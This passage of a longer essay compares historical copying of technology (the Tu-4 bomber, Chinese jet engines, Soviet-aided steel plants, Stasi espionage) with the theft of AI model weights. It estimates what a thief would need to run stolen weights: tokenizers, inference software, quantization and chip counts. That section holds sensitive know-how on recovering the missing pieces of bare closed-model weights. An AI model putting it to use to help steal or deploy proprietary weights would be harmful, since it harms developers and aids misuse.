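Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the bomber within two years. Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference, and flew a third to train crews and collect data. They also took parts from the wreck. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece, analysed its materials, and produced thousands of drawings.

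Soviet engineers could not copy the American bomber exactly because Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses and could not switch to American ones. For each aluminium part, the engineers had to work out how much strength it needed and then choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet. Using the thicker sheet everywhere would have made the plane too heavy. They kept the finished bomber within 1% of its intended weight, which required good knowledge of aircraft structures as well as careful measurement.

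Engineers could identify the materials in the American aircraft by analysis, but Soviet factories then had to change their methods to make suitable equivalents. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult. The hardest system to copy was probably the fire control, which used switches and other parts that Soviet industry had never made. Its small computers aimed the guns remotely because the crew sat in a pressurized cabin.

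Tupolev called on scores of design bureaus, dozens of research institutes and hundreds of factories. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products or methods, but he insisted that they match the sample. Changing one part could force changes in others, and he feared that the secret police might treat even an innocent change as treason. At the first assembly plant, thousands of workers had to learn new skills, working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

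Strict copying also preserved any features whose purpose the engineers did not understand, like the short leads on the early lasers. The method wastes effort on unimportant details, but Stalin was willing to accept that.

The Soviet Union already had most of the skill it needed to build engines for its copy of the B-29. Its factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and developed many versions of them, so Tupolev could use a Soviet engine in place of the B-29's Wright R-3350. The Soviet engine still had some of the same early faults as the American one, including fires. The substitution shows how much a copier's progress depends on what it knew before it obtained the specimen.

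The first Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29, left the factory in February 1947 and flew in May, about 23 months after Stalin's order. More than 270 were in service by 1950. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* reports that the Soviet air force had not expected a heavy bomber of its own design until the early 1950s, so copying appears to have saved a few years.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, is evidence that a complex machine can be copied without its makers' help. But Tupolev's project had exceptional priority, and Soviet designers had led the world in large bombers during the 1930s. Much of the project's two years went into new materials, tools and suppliers, though the workers using the new materials and tools had to develop their skills at the same time.

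As with the American chemical firms, the people who copied the bomber also gained experience they could use elsewhere. A passenger version with the same basic design flew in November 1946, six months before the bomber. The aviation historian Walter Boyne, who wrote the magazine's account, thinks the project brought the whole Soviet aircraft industry up to date, down to its smallest suppliers.

### Chinese fighters and jet engines

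*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it used to be and no longer saves time or money. A modern fighter has many systems that must work together, and a copier has to get each system right as well as the connections between them. Gilli and Gilli are disputing the "advantage of backwardness", which many scholars of international relations had assumed rising countries enjoy. On that view, a rising country benefits because it can use other countries' research without paying for it.

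The Gillis' two main cases are a century apart. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, whose heavy guns had made older ships obsolete. China, however, was still struggling to match American stealth fighters when they wrote, despite extensive espionage. According to the Ingenium museum article, China appears to have downloaded a lot of information in 2007 about the F-35, the newest American fighter.

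Jet engines were one of China's main weaknesses. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) said that China lagged in turbofans, the engines used in fighters, as well as in stealth and aerospace software. China had also had engine trouble with the J-15, an older-generation fighter. Even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft, according to the article. A factory therefore has to make every engine reliable, which is much harder than making one that runs. Drawings can specify the required quality, but the manufacturer also needs suitable materials, precise machines, and staff who can find out why a part has failed.

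The Gillis attribute part of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which they wrote in War on the Rocks makes up much of the know-how for new weapons. They quoted a remark by the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Complexity is a separate obstacle. Even if the builders had written everything down, anyone copying their work would still have to make thousands of parts and test how they behave together.

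Their comparison is weaker because the two countries had very different starting points. Germany before 1914 was one of the world's leading industrial powers and already had experienced shipbuilders. China began much further behind the United States. Some of the contrast between the battleships and the fighters may therefore be due to the copying country's starting point rather than the weapon's complexity. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which also includes the Gillis' response.

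The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2014 testimony *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* gives a more favourable view of Chinese manufacturing. It credits the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better factories combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. The witness thought manufacturing was no longer an obstacle, but that China's own applied research was not yet good enough to develop modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles. On this account, stolen information was useful because China could already make things. The Gillis' evidence about engines suggests the witness was too optimistic about at least one kind of manufacturing.

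The Tu-4 does not directly contradict the Gillis' argument, because Tupolev had complete aircraft to take apart, whereas a stolen F-35 file provides information but no metal to analyse. He also had to match only a bomber already in service, while a modern fighter may have changed by the time a copier has reproduced it. The Chinese record is evidence of a long delay up to 2019, but it does not show whether China could close the gap with more years of practice, as the American chemical firms eventually did.

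## Measurements of what it costs to transfer manufacturing know-how

The histories of dyes, ammonia and jet engines show long delays, but they rarely separate the cost of learning from the cost of buildings, materials and bad planning. A few economists have tried to measure the cost of learning separately. The simplest cases involve companies that wanted the transfer to work, since secrecy was less of an obstacle.

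### What willing partners spend

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied the cost of moving a manufacturing technology between plants in different countries. He measured this cost as the value of the resources that firms must use to make the transfer succeed. It includes engineers' time but not licence fees, because paying a fee uses up no labour or materials.

The study covered 26 projects. Writers usually quote it as finding that transfer costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. They also cite it for the finding that a company spends less on a transfer if it has already started up the same process elsewhere.

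For a plant that costs $100 million in total, transferring the technology would account for $19 million at the average share, $2 million at the lowest share in the range, and $59 million at the highest. If experience cut the average transfer cost by a quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, the transfer for the next plant would cost about $14 million.

Part of the 19% pays for handling explicit knowledge, such as redrawing plans to suit local suppliers, and the figure leaves out whatever the recipient's staff already knew, so it is not a measure of tacit knowledge. The sample has only 26 projects, so a few expensive ones could move the average. Firms presumably avoid transfers they expect to be ruinous, so the most difficult cases may never have entered the sample.

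A transfer would probably cost a thief more than a willing recipient, because a thief who has only the files gets no help from the supplier. The supplier's engineers can point out which dimensions matter and which ones a builder can ignore, something the laser builders with the banister rail found out for themselves. Much of the experience that makes later transfers cheaper also belongs to the supplier, whose staff have already seen a start-up go wrong.

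If working alone triples the cost of the transfer, from $19 million to $57 million, the plant costs $138 million instead of $100 million. That is a large extra cost for a company with competitors, but a government that badly wants the product might readily pay it, especially as it has saved the licence fee and the cost of the original research. The government may care more about the delay than the added cost.

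Teece's later article, *The Market for Know-How and the Efficient International Transfer of Technology*, examines how the cost of a transfer depends on codification, the extent to which the knowledge has been made explicit. He argues that know-how is awkward to sell to an outsider, and that multinational firms avoid many of the difficulties by moving it between their own branches. Eden, Levitas and Martinez conclude that small firms face higher costs than multinationals in producing and transferring technology, because they are small and lack finance. The companies Teece studied were therefore well placed to keep the cost down.

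### Steel plants with and without Soviet teachers

Teece's figures measure what firms spent on a transfer. They don't show what would have happened if the firms had shipped the machines without sending engineers, which is close to what happened in China.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects. Many of the plants duplicated Soviet ones. The Soviet Union promised modern machinery, blueprints, and experts who would stay for about three years to train Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, as the alliance broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 steel plants from these projects over four decades. When the help stopped, 98 plants had received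 both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and used old Chinese machinery.

Accidents strongly influenced which plants received equipment and training. Works at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan were shipped in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. The experts who were to train the workers arrived late because the furnace was so new that they had to learn to run it themselves, and because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan.

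An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same furnace, he saw workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

Giorcelli and Li compare how the three groups of plants changed after each plant received, or was due to receive, its Soviet help. For the first two years, plants that received only equipment did no better than plants that received nothing. Their advantage in steel output then grew to 12% after seven years, but it later shrank and was no longer statistically detectable after 20 years.

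Training had an effect sooner than the equipment alone, and its effect lasted much longer. Two years after the transfer, the trained plants produced 7.9% more steel than plants that received only the equipment. The lead grew to 19.1% after 20 years and 48.7% after 40, an average of about 1% a year. Total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from given amounts of labour, machinery and materials, showed the same pattern. The equipment alone raised it by 7% after six years, but that gain later faded. Training added 7.6% after two years and 46.4% after 40.

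Some of what the experts taught was ordinary. They introduced regular sampling of the molten iron, which cut the time to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught engineers to service machines before they broke down. Trained plants then scrapped less steel, and their customers rejected less.

The larger difference came when the Soviet machines went out of date. In the 1960s steelmakers elsewhere were changing to the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. Although China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers, the trained plants developed and adopted the process. They were also much more likely to replace their Soviet equipment with continuous casting, a newer way of solidifying steel. Plants that had received only the equipment were no more likely to make either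 change than plants that had received nothing. In this case training seems to have mattered most for adopting the next technology, since plants without training ran the original machines for years, though badly.

The study measures the value of all this teaching, some of which conveyed explicit knowledge, as the Los Alamos course for weapons designers did. Engineers attended classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors learned statistics and planning. The trained plants also set up research laboratories and technicians' schools, which may explain why their lead kept growing long after the Soviet teachers had left. The plants without training also lacked a full set of documents, because the experts took the relevant materials with them when they left. Their situation was therefore closer to that of a thief with the machines and some of the drawings than to that of a thief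 with the complete files.

The help was not assigned at random, so Giorcelli and Li had to check whether the trained plants were already the best ones. The three groups had similar output, productivity and workforces beforehand, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. The government did not give the trained plants more inputs or loans afterwards. These checks are fairly convincing, although they cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

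Managers in the planned economy had reason to exaggerate production, but Giorcelli and Li used internal reports, which other steel producers checked, and customers would have noticed missing deliveries. The pattern also holds outside the steel industry. In 1985, firms that had received both kinds of help produced 41.5% more value added than firms that had received only the equipment, and the gap averaged 52% from 1998 to 2013.

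### Garment workers who changed employers

The Soviet experts meant to teach. In Bangladesh, a company that had acquired foreign know-how passed it on to its competitors without wanting to.

Bangladesh had almost no garment exports when Desh, a local firm, arranged for the Korean company Daewoo to train its workers. Many of the trainees later left. Some opened factories and taught their own workers, who in turn left to start others. In *Industrial Development Through Tacit Knowledge Seeding*, Mostafa and Klepper (2018) use two episodes in the industry's history to study how new firms acquired tacit knowledge. They treat experienced workers from the pioneering firm as the carriers of this knowledge, and relate the later performance of entrants to how the entrants gained access to it.

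The new factories were in a similar position to a thief who recruits staff, because they needed people who had worked at Desh but no help from its managers. Anyone could buy sewing machines and patterns, so a newcomer's main difficulty was organizing a production line that met a foreign buyer's standards. Someone from an established factory had already seen this done.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that workers were not randomly assigned to firms. An able founder with good contacts is more likely to attract experienced staff and would probably have done well without them. Garments are also simpler products than steel or aircraft, so a few experienced people may make more difference in a garment factory than in an engine factory.

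Mottaleb and Sonobe (2011), in *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh*, argue that a single infusion of knowledge, such as the Korean training, is not enough to account for three decades of growth. They collected data from knitwear manufacturers and garment traders to find out how firms kept learning. Many of the original trainees had become traders between local factories and foreign buyers. An export industry regularly learns from its customers what is wrong with its products, a source of feedback that a secret weapons program lacks.

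### East German spies and the productivity gap

The steel and garment studies measure what people add, but the best measurement of what stolen information adds comes from East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies, and the Stasi's database of scientific and technical material survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

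The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. The median informant delivered four items, but one at the East German embassy in Washington sent more than 5,000. Stasi staff tagged every item with keywords, such as "Microelectronics" or "Metallurgy", and passed it on to factories and research institutes that might want it. Some items were physical samples. About 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics, far more than any other subject.

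In a working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to match the items to 16 industries and then estimated this equation:

Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y_E) + η(R_W / Y_W − R_E / Y_E) − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + λ + π + ε

A is total factor productivity in an industry, with W for West Germany and E for East Germany, so the left side is the change in the productivity gap between the two countries over the next three years. S is the number of items the Stasi received about that industry in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's output in millions of euros. R is the number of patent applications, used as a proxy for each country's own research. The next term is included because large gaps tend to close faster than small ones. The terms λ and π account for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all of them in a given period, and ε is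 the unexplained remainder.

A negative ρ means that the productivity gap narrowed more in industries and years for which the spies had recently delivered more information relative to the industry's size. The preferred estimate is −0.049. A typical difference in the flow of information was 1.4 items per million euros of output, and 1.4 × 0.049 is about 0.07. If an industry was three times as productive in West Germany as in East Germany, that much extra spying would reduce the ratio to about 2.8 over three years.

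The Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, or to ones that were falling behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at changes in the flow of stolen information that the Stasi probably did not choose. One test used informants who had been in place since 1970. Another used the loss of productive informants, who often stopped reporting for reasons such as retirement or a change of job. Both tests gave larger effects than the basic estimate. The flow also had no clear connection with how other Western countries were doing relative to West Germany, as one would expect if the spying itself caused the East German gains.

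Most of the material seems to have been useless. The Stasi graded part of it for quality and put only 2.8% of the graded items in the top class, but those items had by far the largest estimated effect. Items graded low also appeared to help more than those graded average, so the grades are an imperfect guide.

Spying worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, the effect of each item was about six times as large as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. In the quarter with the largest gaps, Glitz and Meyersson could not detect any effect. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries could make better use of the stolen knowledge.

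The published estimate is that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. By the working paper's figures, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%. The working paper's estimate of the reduction was only about 6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The data cover only 16 industries, and the productivity figures are based on later reconstructions of East German statistics.

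### Whether spying displaced research

Stolen information may have replaced some of East Germany's own research. When the flow of items about an industry rose, East German patent applications in that industry fell over the next three years, while West German applications did not change. By the working paper's estimate, the typical increase of 1.4 items per million euros was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros, roughly half the average of 0.31. This estimate is less precise than the one for productivity.

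OODA Loop quotes Meyersson calling espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's technical files, considers the whole effort a failure because the secrecy it required conflicted with the openness science needs.

However, patent counts may exaggerate the loss of research. Hünermund and Hipp (2024) note in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* that the East German patent office had novelty standards broadly similar to those in the West. Engineers who spent three years reproducing a West German process might have worked as hard as before and learned a great deal, but would have had nothing new to patent. East German inventors also received a payment for each patent, and other state enterprises could use most inventions freely, so the number of applications depended on more than the amount of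 research.

Hünermund and Hipp's main results suggest that copying did not ruin East German inventors. The researchers traced more than 25,000 inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or reorganized. Those who had worked in fields with plenty of stolen information were more likely to find new employers and keep patenting in the reunified country. This may be partly because West German employers wanted people familiar with West German technology, which would have been less valuable experience elsewhere.

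Computing shows both the value and the limits of East German spying. By 1970 East German specialists had obtained and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 a firm in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered several items over the following years. The Stasi recorded the request as "partly" met.

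Over the same period, East Germany fell further behind in computers and electronics. West German productivity in the industry was almost five times the East German level in 1972 and more than five times by 1989. The working paper estimates that without espionage, which brought in about 100,000 stolen items, the 1989 figure would have been between six and seven times.

### How long the gains last

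East Germany gained from stolen information, whereas Chinese plants that received Soviet machines but no training eventually lost their advantage. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies cover different lengths of time. The East German equation covers the three years after the information arrived. The Chinese plants without training also had a growing advantage by their third year, and it kept growing until about the seventh, so anyone who had measured them only over that period would have concluded that equipment was enough.

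The supply of help also differed. The Chinese plants received one set of machines, which were obsolete by the late 1960s. The Stasi received more than 8,000 items in a typical year, so East German factories could replace old information with new. A steady supply can make it hard to see how quickly each item loses its value.

East Germany also had far more people who could use what it stole. It employed a larger share of its workforce in research and development than West Germany did, and its population was on average better educated. China in the 1950s was so short of engineers that it depended on Soviet teachers to train them. Even in East Germany, the gains were concentrated in industries that already knew most of what their Western counterparts knew.

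Skilled people are not enough if their employer has them copying all the time. The trained Chinese steelworkers, cut off from foreign help, had to work out the next process themselves and succeeded. East German electronics engineers had better schooling and a constant supply of Western designs, but the designs kept changing before the engineers had caught up. China's isolation may have forced its plants to learn, but they also had more time because steelmaking changed more slowly than microchips.

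Nobody can determine how long East Germany's gains would have lasted after the informants stopped reporting, because the Stasi's records end in 1989 and the country ceased to exist within a year.

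## What a file of model weights contains and what it needs to run

East German engineers who received stolen documents or a sample chip still had to make the product themselves, but someone who copies an AI model's weights already has the most expensive part of the product. How much the copy helps depends on how training stores skills in the weights and what else a computer needs to run them.

### How training produces a skill that nobody wrote down

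A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software first turns the text into lists of numbers. Then, in each of many layers, it multiplies the lists by large tables of weights and applies a simple fixed function. The last layer gives the probabilities.

The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training software compares each prediction with the token that really came next in the data and calculates an error, called the loss:

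L = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The software then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new w = w − η(∂L/∂w)

The small number η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over trillions of tokens, and nobody has to write down a rule of grammar or a method for finding a bug.

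Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, contrasts neural networks, the kind of program that has weights, with the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Programmers built expert systems by interviewing human experts and trying to turn their answers into code, so the programs lacked whatever the experts could not put into words. A neural network does not need these interviews. It can eventually sort a jumble of badly handwritten numerals into the right ten classes with almost no instructions.

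Later stages of training use other kinds of feedback. People rank a model's answers, and the software makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The French company Mistral trained its Mistral Large 4 this way for three more weeks in October 2026, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands, rose from 28% to 41%. Engineers have to choose the tasks and rewards, but they do not need to know how to describe a good solution.

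### Where the definition of tacit knowledge fails

MacKenzie and Spinardi, as quoted by Carrigan, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that is unstated, perhaps permanently, and therefore cannot be effectively stored or conveyed by impersonal means alone.

The first half fits most of what a trained model can do. Mistral's engineers can read any weight in the file, but they cannot turn a trillion weights into instructions that a person could follow to write the same code as the model. It is less clear that this will always be impossible, because researchers can already explain what some parts of a network do and may come to explain much more.

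Model weights are explicit knowledge in the literal sense, because they are set down in numbers. But they record a skill in a form that a computer can use and a person cannot, and the definition was not written with such a form in mind. An engineer can learn something about a machine by reading a drawing of it, but learns almost nothing about how to do a model's job by reading a table of its weights.

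The second half of the definition is false for weights. An ordinary disk can store them, and any computer can copy them and check that the copy is exact, without help from the people who built the model.

The inference that unstated knowledge cannot be copied held for people because nobody can read a skill out of one person's nervous system and write it into another's. Being unstated and being impossible to copy always went together, so there was little reason to separate them. The inference fails for a trained model because a computer can copy the model's trained state, whether or not anyone understands it.

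A file of model weights contains all of the model's own abilities, but it leaves out part of the skill of the people who trained it. The argument against the value of stolen documents assumes that they omit part of the skill, so it applies here only to the trainers' skill. For example, anyone can download Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, for free, but the weights do not reveal the size, collection or labelling of its training data, which NVIDIA lists as "Undisclosed".

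### Blueprints, specimens, software and cells

A blueprint is as easy to copy as a file of weights, but its owner still has to build what it describes, and may end up with a laser that, as Collins told Physics Today, "wouldn't lase". Weights do not have to be built, but a reader can learn from a blueprint how the parts fit together, which is mostly not possible with weights.

Model weights resemble a specimen, such as the American bombers that came down in the Soviet Union. Both work without explanation and preserve features whose purpose nobody knows. But copying weights takes only disk space, whereas Tupolev needed hundreds of factories to copy a bomber. Soviet engineers could also tell what a wing was for, while the purpose of a particular weight is usually not obvious.

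Compiled software is the closest of the four comparisons. It can be copied exactly, and people can run it without ever seeing the source code, the readable instructions from which a programmer made it. But somebody wrote those instructions for an ordinary program. The nearest equivalent for a model is the training data together with the code that ran the training, and neither contains a statement of the skill. Weights are also easier to change than compiled software, because their owner can train them further, while changing a compiled program without its source is slow.

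Like model weights, a culture of living cells can do a job that its owner may be unable to explain. It needs outside supplies such as nutrients and an incubator, much as weights need software and chips. A small sample of cells is enough to start a new culture, but cells mutate and die, and keeping them healthy is a skill that laboratories teach at the bench. Weights stored on a disk for ten years don't change, but they also don't multiply by themselves, and each extra copy in use needs more chips.

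### How much of the cost a copy avoids

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because weights combine everything that makes an advanced model hard to produce. This includes the training data, improvements in algorithms, and the training itself, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They argued that someone who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use the model freely. They put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and noted that a user might be able to infer the architecture, the structure of the model before training, from the weights.

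At the 2024 price of $5 per million tokens, a user could generate 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words, before spending as much on running the model as the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. These figures are for older models. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the price of Mistral Large 4 as $2.10 per million tokens of output, less than half the 2024 price. This is the price customers pay, so it may include some profit.

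This is a strong argument about money, but how much a thief saves depends on what they would have used otherwise. Someone who would have downloaded a free open-weight model gains only the difference in quality between the stolen model and the free one. RAND was also concerned mainly with misuse, and a copy that runs slowly or slightly badly may be good enough for that. A company that wanted to sell the model to the public would need more than the two things on RAND's list.

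### What stands between the file and a working system

A developer who publishes a model normally supplies small files and instructions with it, but a file of weights on its own may lack these. The last column below covers that harder case. It is a judgement, because the developers of closed models do not publish how they package them.

| Requirement | Purpose | Open-weight model | Bare weights of a closed model |
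|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sets how many bits store each weight | Included in the file | Included in the file |
| Architecture details | Specify which calculations to do, and in what order | Publicly available | Mostly recoverable from the file |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | Publicly available | Missing, perhaps recoverable with effort |
| Prompt format and settings | Mark who is speaking and control how the model picks tokens | Publicly available | Missing, partly recoverable by trial |
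| Inference software | Carries out the calculations | Publicly available | Publicly available, but may need changes |
| Chips | Hold the weights and do the arithmetic | Missing | Missing |
| Agent tools | Let the model run code, search and use files | Publicly available | Publicly available, except for the developer's own |

Most of the architecture can be recovered from the sizes of the tables of weights, which show how many layers there are and how wide they are. Some design choices can't be recovered this way. Mistral Large 4 divides much of its network into blocks called experts and, by Maier's account, sends each token through 4 of the 128, plus one that all tokens share. Somebody examining the tables could count the 128 experts, but the number 4 is normally a setting in a separate file. They could probably find it by trial, as there are few plausible values and a wrong one should produce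 worse text.

Even a complete set of model files needs compatible software. vLLM is a free program for running models, and vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* warns that versions before 0.20.0 load that model but mishandle the format in which it writes its reasoning and its requests to use tools. The older software therefore could not turn complete, correct weights into a working agent. Programmers working in public fixed this for a published model, but the owner of an unpublished model with an unusual design would have to write the fix.

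A weights file stores the weights at a set numerical precision, but owners often reduce that precision to save memory. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* recommends a version of an earlier Mistral model with 4-bit weights because it performs much like the 8-bit one. But the 4-bit version performed worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and slightly worse with images, the latter probably because the people who converted it calibrated it mainly on text. Moonshot avoided part of this problem with Kimi K3 by training it with 4-bit weights from an early stage of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run.

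A model becomes an agent when other software lets it act, for example by running the code it writes and returning the result. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, explains how to connect the model to web search and to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A developer may have better tools in-house, and a model trained with those tools might perform worse with substitutes.

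Most of the missing items are easier to replace than the unwritten details that delayed the laser builders. A wrong tokenizer produces gibberish at once, and the user can try another within minutes. Smaller mistakes cause more trouble because the model still works, but slightly worse. The Glasgow physicists had the same difficulty with sapphire, but they had the Russian figures to aim for. The developer's benchmark scores give users of a published model a similar target, but someone with a secret model might have nothing to compare it with.

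### A trillion-parameter example

Chips are the one item that no file can supply, and the number needed depends mainly on memory. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model, so for this purpose it is the same as a weight. The memory needed for the weights alone is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4 has about 1,050 billion parameters, which take up 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 525 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger, partly because the people who compress a model usually leave its most sensitive parts at higher precision. The table uses Unsloth's figures for file size, advised memory and agreement. The number of chips is the advised memory divided by the 141 gigabytes on an Nvidia H200, a common AI accelerator, rounded up.

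| Bits per weight | File size (GB) | Memory advised (GB) | H200 chips, at least | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,200 | 9 | Not given |
| 4 | 605 | 630 | 5 | 97.8% |
| 2 | 378 | 310–390 | 3 | 95.6% |
| 1 | 233 | 256–270 | 2 | 90.6% |

The last column shows how often each version's most likely token matches the original model's. At 4 bits they differ about once in 45 tokens, and at 1 bit about once in 11. Unsloth, which distributes the smaller versions, made these measurements itself. Many of the differences are harmless, since two words may do equally well, but one wrong token in a long piece of code can spoil the result. Agreement is therefore only a rough guide to how well the smaller versions do real work.

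All the weights have to be in memory, even though the model uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token, because the next token may need different experts. The machine also needs room for a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, which grows with the length of the text. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the documentation for a cut-down version of another large model, recommends eight H200 GPUs for the full version. The full version takes up about 555 gigabytes and four H200s provide 564, which leaves too little room for a usable cache.

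Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so one server of H200s would hold the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 with about 500 gigabytes of memory to spare. The 8-bit version would leave only 13 gigabytes, so in practice it would need a second server or chips with more memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) likewise lists an eight-chip server with more than a terabyte of memory as the requirement. A user willing to accept slow output can use less hardware. Unsloth says the smallest version should fit on a desktop Mac with 256 gigabytes.

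Training took far more chips. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral used 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months, and Maier gives the number as 3,800. Eight of those chips could not have trained the model, because training needs much more memory than inference, but with enough memory they would have taken about 80 years.

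### From one copy to millions of users

One server can run a model for a small team, but a public service needs many. Suppose, for illustration, that one eight-chip server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its conversations. A service with a million conversations in progress, each needing 50 tokens a second, would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. That is about 20 times as many chips as Mistral used for training. Replacing the million people with as many automated agents would not reduce the number of chips needed.

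Chips therefore limit how much an owner can use stolen weights, but barely limit whether the owner can run them at all. Fissile material was a similar constraint in the nuclear programs, but a country without enough of it had no bomb, while an owner with few chips still has a working model and can choose which tasks to give it. An owner can also rent chips or reuse them for the next model. A chip shortage is thus a bigger obstacle for a government that wants to use a stolen model across its economy than for a small group that wants to use it for a single purpose.

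An operator's skill somewhat affects how much work the chips can do. When many requests begin with the same text, such as the same code, a server can cache its earlier results and process only what is new. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot reports finding more than 90% of what it needs for coding work in this cache, and that a new installation cannot expect the same because its traffic is different. If that figure refers to input tokens, Moonshot processes less than a tenth of them afresh, and a newcomer who managed 50% would process more than five times as many for the same work. The weights don't contain this know-how, and some of it may well be tacit. An operator without it can still run the model, but the service will be more expensive.

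### What Collins thinks language models lack

Weights can pass on only the skills the model acquired in training. Harry Collins, whose laser study began this line of research, doubts that these include everything human experts know. In his 2024 paper, he argues that intelligence belongs to societies and that individuals acquire it by growing up and working in groups. A child learns to talk and to tell truth from falsehood in a family, and a scientist later learns a specialty in a small circle of colleagues who trust one another. A language model starts with the internet, where Collins thinks reliable groups and cranks look much alike.

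Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply this to research. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the usual design of their detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors seemed mostly to cite one another, and the paper read like a familiar kind of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in closed groups, which language models are not part of. Practical discoveries, such as the need for a short capacitor lead in the laser, also spread through personal contact first, so they would reach a model trained on text late.

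They accept that a model might happen to reach similar judgements through statistics alone, since few papers cite fringe journals. They expect models to learn from speech before long, and can imagine placing one among the physicists to pick up their understanding as Collins did over 45 years. They say that, like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They also worry that unfiltered speech would flood a model with unreliable claims, because recorded talk lacks the control that scientific groups have over who takes part.

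Their account of how models improve is less convincing. They argue that models seem to get cleverer chiefly because people write down more correct answers or adjust the models by hand, and they predict that the technology will not exceed human understanding. But Collins himself describes networks that became unbeatable at chess by playing millions of games against themselves, with no new human writing. He treats chess as a special case because its rules are fixed, but reinforcement learning extends the method to any task where a computer can check the result, including much of programming. Mistral's gain of 13 percentage points in three weeks is hard to attribute to changes in what people had written in the meantime. The argument is stronger for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, such as deciding which unorthodox paper deserves a week's attention.

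Even if Collins and Thorne are right about what models lack, their argument applies equally to the original weights and a stolen copy, because the two are identical. The developer and the thief may still get different results. A laboratory that owns the model can give its answers to experienced specialists, who will notice when an answer relies on a crank's claims or omits something that everyone in the field knows. Someone who stole the model because they had no such specialists would have to trust the answers or test them.

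## How outsiders have fared with leaked and openly released weights

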